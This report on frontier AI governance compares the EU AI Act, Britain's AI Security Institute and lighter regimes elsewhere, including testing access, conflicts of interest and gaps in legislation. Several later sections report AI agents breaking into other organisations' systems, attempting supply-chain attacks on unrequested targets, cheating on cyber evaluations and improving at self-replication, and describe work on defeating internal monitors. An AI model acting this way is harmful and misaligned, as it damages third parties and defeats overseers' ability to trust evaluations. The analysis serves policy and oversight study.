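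The Commission used its new powers within a month. It wrote to some of the most advanced developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It also told more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the letters to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Despite the title, Article 91 obliges a model provider to answer.

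In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A safety institute without legal powers could have asked the same questions, but the companies could have declined to answer or given a selective account without risking a fine.

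In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used, and to be ready to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. So far the Commission has mainly gathered information. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so it would be unfair to call the regime a failure because nobody has paid a fine yet.

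Pressure from the US may discourage the EU from tougher action. Soares reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Most frontier developers are American, so any large fine under the AI Act could start a trade dispute. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

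EU law now combines lighter rules for uses of AI with firm rules for frontier models. Its rules for uses remain much heavier than Britain's, even after the delay. Its frontier rules include a power to withdraw a dangerous model, which British and American federal officials lack. Whether those rules give much assurance depends on whether the Commission has enough staff and political will to enforce them, which it has yet to show.

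### Five lighter approaches

South Korea's rules come closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and that meet some other criteria. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it.

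South Korea's penalties are tiny by comparison. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The duties may still have some effect, because most large companies prefer not to defy a ministry openly. The country's safety institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research centre, studies and evaluates AI but leaves enforcement to the ministry.

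Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, imposes no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. This could work reasonably well with Japanese firms that depend on good relations with ministries, but it is less likely to restrain a foreign frontier developer with little business in Japan. Japan's AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guides to testing and works with counterparts abroad, but it has no legal right to access models.

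India decided against a new AI law for now. Its November 2025 governance guidelines rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures, and assign technical work to a safety institute that links universities and other research bodies. In February 2026, India added binding rules that require online platforms to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material faster. Those rules address everyday harms such as deepfakes, and a developer could comply with all of them without testing whether its model helps people build weapons.

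Australia and Canada both came close to stricter laws. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses and for advanced general-purpose models. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped them and chose to rely on existing law. This was a rollback of a promised rule, although Australian companies never had to follow the guardrails. A week before releasing the plan, ministers had announced an AI Safety Institute, due to open in early 2026, to test models and advise regulators.

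Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order audits and halt the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada still had a voluntary code from 2023 and a safety institute that the government had launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In 2026 Canada proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supports.

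There is a reasonable argument for these choices. Few frontier developers are based in the five countries, and a company that tests a model carefully to comply with EU law will usually sell the same model in Australia or Canada. A smaller country can therefore get some of the benefit of EU law without paying for a regulator. But it does not get the same assurance as the EU, because Article 55 keeps the information providers give the Commission confidential. Australian officials have no right to read it, and a recall in Europe would not oblige the company to withdraw the model anywhere else.

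The table compares the legal means each government has to obtain assurance about frontier models, excluding anything companies volunteer. For the five countries outside the EU, it shows the law at the start of 2026, with the Korean act in effect.

| Government | Stated standard | Access to information | Independent check | Power to act on a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Partial: state-of-the-art evaluation, but no common risk limit | Yes: documents and the model itself | Yes: the Commission or experts it appoints | Yes: restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
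| South Korea | Partial: a duty to assess and reduce risks, but no common risk limit | Partial: developers report results, and the ministry can investigate | Partial: ministry investigation, with no compulsory outside testing | Weak: orders to stop or correct a breach, with fines of up to 30 million won after the grace period |
| Japan | No: guidelines only | Weak: investigations without penalties | No | No: guidance and advice only |
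| India | No: guidelines only | No specific power | No | No specific power |
| Australia | No: the government dropped its proposed guardrails | No specific power | No | No specific power |
| Canada | No: voluntary code only | No specific power | No | No specific power |

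## Where do the two aims conflict inside a government?

A government with no legal right to inspect frontier models relies on the goodwill of the companies that build them, and often of those companies' home country. It may also want their investment. Officials therefore have reasons to be lenient with developers, even if everyone involved is honest. Britain provides the best-documented examples, because its institute tests American models and MPs have repeatedly pressed ministers about the terms.

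### One department with two jobs

A body has a double mandate if it both promotes an industry and vouches for its safety. Britain's technology department had one when it ran AISI while trying to build up the country's AI industry. Promotion usually has the advantage in such a department, because a minister can announce a new data centre with a date and a number of jobs, while a disaster that testing prevented gets no such announcement.

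The government gave the institute a promotional purpose. Its February 2025 announcement of the new name, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, said that a revitalised AISI would boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy. But if the institute does its job honestly, some of its findings should reduce that confidence.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Her answer did not mention the institute. A double mandate would produce this kind of answer, but it is only weak evidence of a conflict because ministers dodge questions for many reasons.

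The government usually replies that promoting AI and keeping it safe support each other, since people adopt technology they trust. AISI also now sits in the Cabinet Office, further from the officials who promote the industry. But the same minister still speaks for both jobs. In July 2026 Narayan said most of the government's focus was on spreading the use of AI, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), and in October he announced AISI's latest tests. Burnham's new Cabinet committee also combines the two jobs. 10 Downing Street says it will "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely".

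A double mandate makes regulatory capture more likely. Capture means officials come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee, often because they rely on those companies for information and gradually adopt their assumptions. The Lords committee that wanted more attention to opportunity in 2024 also recommended stronger governance in the technology department and the regulators to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

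Captured officials could also write overly strict rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes that many people in the big American companies sincerely fear AI. But he also points out in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper open-weight models threaten those companies' business. A September report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the open models only about four months behind. A licensing requirement that no open-weight developer could meet would therefore greatly benefit OpenAI and Anthropic.

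### Needing permission to test

AISI can test a company's models only if the company agrees, so a company that the institute embarrasses can legally offer less time, a less revealing version or no access at all next time. The resulting pressure on officials is hard to detect because it mostly affects what they choose not to say.

At the hearing in July 2026, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised two cases in which AISI's testing seemed incomplete. AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan denied that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail, whereas a regulator with a right of access might have complained publicly. In the same answer, he called Britain's ability to get access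 "very tenuous".

Soon afterwards, on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

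There is no good evidence that this was punishment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI's report on Mythos 5 is evidence against this mechanism, since the institute criticised a company whose cooperation it needed. The government's response fits the mechanism better. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with partners "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Officials may have complained in private, but in public they offered only reassurance.

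### Staying in step with Washington

The companies' home government can also cut off access. In September 2026, Darren Jones, who served in Starmer's Cabinet, wrote that Britain has special access to American models through AISI and that this is partly why the government wants to "remain in lock step" with the United States, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Jones had inside experience, but he was explaining other ministers' motives and offered no document to prove them.

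He was urging Burnham to sign the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb launched on 21 September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* summarises its three requests:

- Developers should test models before deployment as a mandatory step, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
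- Governments should agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- Members of the United Nations should explore a new institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the declaration, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. The United States, China, Britain and France did not.

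The declaration isn't binding, and Australia's prime minister signed it less than a year after his government had dropped its own mandatory guardrails, so signing it has few consequences at home. This supports Jones's explanation, because Britain's main reason to refuse would then be the reaction abroad. But dependence on access can't explain every refusal, because France also stayed out, and Narayan says that only Britain and the United States get to test these companies' unreleased models.

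According to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Burnham replied that Britain's G20 plan would bring together "welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's. He wanted Britain to be an honest broker, and a broker has some reason not to join one side before negotiations begin. He also said he would want to assure President Trump that Britain was looking for a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and having no more guardrails. Hours before Burnham spoke to the UN, Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI.

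Some people in Labour have explained the missing AI bill in a similar way. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, relays a Guardian report that ministers had put off the bill to please the Trump administration. In February 2025 Britain had also joined the United States in declining to sign an international AI pledge at a Paris summit. Chi Onwurah's committee asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to American criticism of European rules. The technology department said it still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals and would hold a public consultation "in due course". The Guardian's sources were anonymous and Onwurah was asking a question, so the link between the delay and American pressure is plausible but unproven.

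The evidence that Washington can interrupt access is much stronger. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee, reminded Narayan that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models and asked how Britain could reduce the risk. Narayan answered that Britain should secure enough of the technology it can't make, buy from several suppliers, and become very good at a few things that others need. This plan is sensible for chips, but it could take years and does little for a tester who needs access to an American model next month.

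In September the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model", according to ITPro. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked about it, Narayan said he was confident of testing the latest generation, but warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

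By then Britain had passed no frontier AI law and had refused to sign the declaration, but this restraint had not secured reliable access. Supporters of the policy can fairly say that the interruption was short and might have lasted longer if Britain had been less friendly.

### A threat that gets weaker

Light-touch governments often say they will legislate if companies behave badly. A company will take this seriously only if it thinks bad behaviour makes a law more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough safety test would cost a company £10 million in delayed sales and a new law would cost it £100 million. Skipping the test then pays unless it raises the chance of a law by more than ten percentage points. Each time ministers postpone a bill, companies have reason to think a law is less likely.

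British ministers have given companies several such reasons. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year, but he did not. The following March the department was promising a consultation without a date. LBC reports that in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, officials told developers they expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate for it. At Labour's conference Narayan then dismissed the idea of a superintelligence bill, as Breese found, but on 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

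Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, told ITPro that the measures that came with this promise included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

A week later ministers tabled their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reads it as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes something narrower, a way for the government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with regulations to follow. By the time MPs debated the clause in November, it let officials gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. When Onwurah asked the minister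 for an example, he said he might have to write to her.

Miller works for a company that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. But if his description is accurate, a developer that refuses a pre-release test and causes no incident has little to fear from the clause. Reporting a near miss would also remain voluntary.

Companies have seen serious failures pass without a strong legal response. This matters more than the lack of an AI bill, which doesn't by itself prove that the threat of legislation is empty, because a successful threat never needs to be carried out.

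### Staff, money and parliamentary time

Parliament can pass only a limited number of government bills in a year. At the July hearing Blair McDougall, a business minister, said the government was bringing forward a Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill that would create sandboxes, which he expected regulators to use heavily for AI. Ministers had found time for a bill to encourage new uses of AI but not for one on frontier safety. McDougall argued, fairly, that sandboxes can provide rules where none exist, for example for self-steering ships, but that doesn't explain why the growth bill came first.

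Specialists are also in short supply. Besides testing models, AISI is working with two other bodies on how to contain AI agents that go wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Burnham has since asked it to draft the G20 standards and offered its expertise to other countries. These are reasonable requests, but each takes people away from other work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the government must protect and strengthen AISI's access to talent. According to Nation.Cymru, the Financial Times reported in September that some staff at AISI and leading AI companies were off work with stress because they thought the technology was unsafe to release.

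Ministers have limited time too. Narayan told MPs that one of the first things he did in the job was negotiate for 100,000 advanced chips, and that he had also visited several chip companies. A minister for AI should probably do this, but the same person is responsible for deciding whether Britain needs a safety law.

A shortage of money is the easiest kind to fix. The government's best response is the extra £500 million in the Budget, though only part of it is for testing frontier AI.

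### The case for staying friendly

Narayan defends the present arrangement by its results. He told the committee in July that no country, at least outside the United States, had obtained unreleased models through legislation, and that Britain had obtained them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because it had built an institute worth working with. He did not rule out a law, but thought that anyone who wanted to change a working system should first show that the change would improve it.

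This argument is strong because a company can obey a legal demand for access while sending its least helpful staff and the minimum number of documents. Scientists it trusts may get candid answers and early warnings. No leading American developer has to offer Britain an unreleased model, so a hostile regulator in London could lose access it has no practical way to compel.

Narayan also questioned how much a power to stop models would achieve. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop a dangerous release, and added that it could not stop capable models from China either. He therefore wanted the country to understand the risks and strengthen its defences. But a law needn't stop every dangerous model to be useful, because it could still delay one from a company that wants to sell to British customers.

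There is also a reasonable case for letting one department weigh both aims. People blame a safety-only regulator for approving a dangerous model, but not for delaying a medical discovery by a year. A minister who answers for both has more reason to balance them, and Parliament knows whom to hold responsible. The Commons committee partly agrees, saying that elected ministers should decide which risks society accepts. But ministers need honest measurements to weigh risks properly, and it would be safer if the people measuring those risks had no duty to promote the industry.

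### What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The best test of this disagreement would come if Britain made pre-release testing compulsory. The supporters of friendly relations would have been right if developers then shared less or Washington delayed more models, while their critics would have been right if access became steadier. Researchers would need to compare Britain with countries that had not changed their laws, to account for American restrictions that apply to everyone.

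The EU should offer another comparison once the European Commission has used its new powers for a year or two. Observers could then see whether its officials learn as much as AISI's do, and how early. The comparison is imperfect because the Commission's power mostly concerns models on the market.

AISI's records would help show how the double mandate affects its work. After a suitable delay, the government could publish what the institute found, what it asked each company to change, whether the company did so, and whether any minister delayed or softened a report. Independent evaluators could then check whether AISI had missed or played down problems in the same models. Records of how long AISI had to test each model would show whether companies it had criticised gave it less time afterwards.

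### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once ended a double mandate by abolishing the agency that held it. A 1954 law had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. In the mid-1960s its experts re-examined the worst possible reactor accident and got more alarming results than an earlier study had. The commission kept this work from the public until 1973. In 1974 Congress gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved research and development to a separate agency.

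After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry found that the commission's promotional attitude still influenced some of its successor's work. Later critics complained instead that a safety regulator had too little reason to care whether anyone built a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

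A split would achieve less in Britain unless it came with new powers. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a licence, and the regulator split from it inherited that authority. AISI has no such authority, so independence alone would only make it a more outspoken adviser. In 2024, Labour planned to combine independence with new powers. Its promised bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run directly, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The Commons committee now prefers to keep AISI as a source of technical evidence and create a separate regulator. The Society for Computers & Law reports that this regulator could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

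## What can a government safety institute establish without legal powers?

A well-funded safety institute can find out what a model is capable of and how easily people can get past its safeguards, provided the developer hands the model over. It can't discover what a company chooses to hide or make anyone act on its results. Britain's AISI is the best available test of how much a government can learn this way. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, its American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, which puts AISI's at roughly $80 million.

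### How a voluntary test works

The arrangement began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but accounts differ on what the companies promised. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, said in a statement reproduced by Wired-Gov that developers had agreed to submit new models to the institute. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote only that countries and leading companies had recognised the importance of collaborating on testing. A company that understood the agreement this way could decline a test without breaking its word. The institute now relies on voluntary agreements with individual developers.

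AISI lacks the capacity to test every model that companies release. It picks those most likely to have dangerous capabilities, judging by factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model will be.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), staff design the tests and draft parts of the report before they receive a model, because the company may be about to release it. They give each company and each test a code name, and share information only with colleagues who need it.

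AISI then wants both the version of the model that the public will use and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and discuss the company's own test results with its staff. Developers decide how much of this to allow. By September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

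The institute described three tiers of testing, in which worrying results at one tier lead to the next:

1. Light. Automated tests cover many subjects in a few days, or in one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
2. Standard. Staff spend one to two weeks looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities and defeat its safeguards.
3. Elevated. Experts examine the model in depth for several weeks, and AISI may also study how much the model helps people with a task.

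If a model needed all three and AISI ran them one after another, they would take well over a month, so the 30 days that developers may give American officials under Trump's June order would probably be too short. Across the industry, outside testers get anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 working days.

In the automated tests, an AI model marks answers using a guide written by experts, and AISI checks its marking against human scores. Agents get practical tasks, such as breaking into a computer system to find a hidden "flag". Experts also try to misuse the model being tested. The most realistic method compares people who have that model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search, but this takes too long for AISI to do it for every danger.

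AISI gives its findings to the developer, ideally before release, and the company decides what to do about them. AISI doesn't guarantee that its findings are accurate, and it wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and publishes only some of the results.

The government won't say which models the institute has seen. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had to Gemini 3. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the public often can't tell whether AISI found little wrong with a model or never tested it.

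### What has AISI found?

In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to "tangible changes" before release, as Parallel Parliament records. He had given the same figure six months earlier, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so it is probably a rounded minimum that nobody had updated.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published accounts of working with AISI and its American counterpart to find and fix weaknesses, so a minister's word is not the only evidence of the benefits. But these numbers don't measure how many of the weaknesses developers fixed or how well the fixes worked.

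The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) general findings are more informative. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer one's safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request, though AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. Models' success rate in AISI's tests of self-replication, the ability to copy themselves, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

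An evaluation from September 2026 shows the strengths and limits of this approach. AISI used a simulation to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, on targets nobody had asked it to attack. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity were switched off, so the test doesn't show how often the public version would do this.

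AISI published that comparison, which a company could have kept to itself, but it did so on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. There is also no agreed limit on how often a model may do this. OpenAI could treat 29.2% as a reason to keep its filters on, an official could treat it as a reason to stop the release, and no British standard would settle the disagreement.

A government safety institute can test open-weight models without a company's permission, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This helps governments plan their defences, since it suggests that a dangerous ability in this year's best closed model may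 be freely available next year. But these tests come too late to influence the release of the open models.

AISI has been fairly candid about weaknesses in its tests. It found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear, so a reassuring score may only mean that the tester set a low limit on computing power. New legal powers wouldn't solve either problem, though they could give testers more time to work on them.

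### Which models does AISI get to see?

In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that refused and report its reasons. Naming them would have been an easy way to put pressure on companies without a new law. Narayan's refusal to comment in January 2026 shows that the government was still keeping such information private.

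Access later improved a lot. In August 2026 Narayan said Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The White House interrupted this access in September by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

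Washington has since dropped the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers can again share models with AISI before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access was restored, which matches the time between the news reports of the request and of its reversal. But on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became known, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. So the interruption probably lasted longer than 17 days, at least for Anthropic.

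A British law requiring companies to show their models to AISI might have helped. The White House had made a request rather than an order, so a company could have cited its legal duty in reply. Such a law would also protect AISI against companies that were reluctant to share their models. But if Washington had used export controls, as it did in June, an American company would almost certainly have put American law first.

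Even when AISI has access to a model, it can't prevent harm that the company later allows. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. The criticism is slightly unfair to AISI, which had no power to stop Grok's release and may not have had access to the model, but it is much fairer when applied to any minister who cites AISI when asked how the government prevents such harm.

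Parliament has also had trouble getting information from the institute. In July 2026 Liam Byrne's Commons committee asked for a meeting with AISI, which didn't confirm the request for almost two months and then proposed a date in a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. The late reply isn't evidence of concealment, but a government that wants people to rely on confidential tests should at least make the testers easy for MPs to question.

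### Which of the ten gaps need a law?

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table groups them under the four requirements of assurance, keeping the committee's numbering. It separates what an institute could do with enough money and willing companies from what would require legislation.

| Requirement | Gap | What a voluntary institute can do | What needs a statute |
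| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated standard | I. No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Propose thresholds and design tests for them | Binding developers to the thresholds |
| Access to information | II. No statutory power of access to models | Test what companies share, and open-weight models once released | Guaranteed access before release |
| Access to information | V. No required safety evidence before release | Ask for evidence and help companies produce it | A duty to provide it |
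| Access to information | VI. No mandatory incident reporting | Receive voluntary reports | A duty to report, with a deadline |
| Access to information | X. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Listen in confidence | Protection from dismissal and lawsuits |
| Independent check | III. No independent verification of safety claims | Check claims when a company agrees | A right to check without the company's agreement |
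| Power to act | IV. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Test a company's controls when invited, and publish good practice | Controls that a regulator can enforce |
| Power to act | VII. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Warn the company, ministers and the public | Orders to pause, restrict or stop |
| Power to act | VIII. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Research safeguards that survive release | Conditions that a developer must meet before release |
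| Power to act | IX. Inadequate liability and redress | Provide technical evidence | Clear liability and routes to compensation |

The first gap is the only one that could mostly be closed without a statute. AISI began work on capability thresholds in 2024, and ministers could adopt a set as official policy now. A published limit would be useful even if companies could ignore it, because outsiders could see which ones did. According to UA.News, AISI warned Burnham in a November letter that several authorities and AI companies say the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds. Without a common limit, it is hard to judge how serious that warning is.

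Funding would help a lot with independent checks. Other safety institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could then certify. This would produce more qualified testers and make AISI less of a bottleneck. But certification doesn't require companies to give testers access, so verification would remain weakest at the companies with the most to hide.

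A voluntary institute can also do useful work inside companies before a model is released. In July 2026 AISI reported early lessons from trying to defeat the systems that frontier developers use to monitor AI internally. A regulator might struggle to get such close cooperation. But the developers had agreed to take part, and the committee wants safeguards to apply during development whether or not a company agrees.

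The need for legislation is clearer for the other gaps. The Society for Computers & Law reports that former employees told the committee about contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. AISI could listen to those staff, but it couldn't release them from a contract or protect their jobs. More money wouldn't give it the authority to pause a training run or award damages.

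A British statute would only partly address the release of models that cannot be recalled. The committee notes that most of the leading open and closed models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Research may help more. In October 2026 AISI reported that keeping dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight biological models worked as a safeguard, though further training might undo it.

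The committee also wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. AISI made a similar proposal in 2024, describing repeated tests throughout a model's life as a more sophisticated approach. Voluntary testing is least dependable after such changes, because the company knows about them first and a new test could delay an update it wants to sell.

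### Who knew what, and when?

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems are a test of voluntary disclosure. A company can't report an incident until it notices it, so the date of discovery matters as much as the date of the incident in judging whether the company reported promptly.

Disclosure was slowest in the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government health data portal. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that officials told the public on 23 September.

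At least 44 of those 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. The government found out 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did, depending on when in August OpenAI learned of it. If the law had required a report within five days of discovery, Australian officials would have heard between 5 and 35 days sooner. They could have checked for damage and fixed the vulnerability earlier, but the breach would already have happened.

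A reporting deadline would not have helped with the first six weeks. A duty to monitor agents and review their records might have, because OpenAI could then have noticed the breach in June. A purely British reporting duty would also have been an odd remedy, because the Australian government would have been informed only if the two governments had agreed to share reports. As things stood, OpenAI had no duty to tell AISI either, although AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September.

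Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The two companies jointly disclosed the incident around 21 July, according to CIO South Africa's *Open weights, open futures*.

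A five-day reporting deadline would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public about a day after identifying its agents. But OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and people were bound to ask who was behind it. In Australia, OpenAI apparently knew about the breach before the government did. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a reporting duty is probably most valuable when the victim hasn't noticed the breach.

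A law could have made more difference to the investigation that followed. METR, the non-profit evaluator, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, but no British official had the authority to demand the same records. A regulator with that authority could have checked OpenAI's account of when it knew and looked for earlier warnings that nobody had acted on.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Under a reporting duty, the victims could have learned of the breaches months earlier if Anthropic had known since the spring, but the duty would have made very little difference if the company discovered them in late July. A regulator would need the company's internal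 records to check the date of discovery.

During one of AISI's own routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and in October explained why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. No law required AISI to be this open. A reporting duty limited to developers would miss some incidents, because outside testers run the same dangerous models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version.

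The American government has moved towards compulsory reporting. According to The Straits Times, Trump's new task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. At the end of November, Burnham's government was still asking companies to report incidents quickly.

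## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have a fairly good record on promises that involve little sacrifice, and in 2026 two of them held back training when no law required it. Their record is worse on promises that outsiders can't check. Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise because it didn't want to stop alone while its rivals carried on. Most of this evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves.

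### The White House commitments

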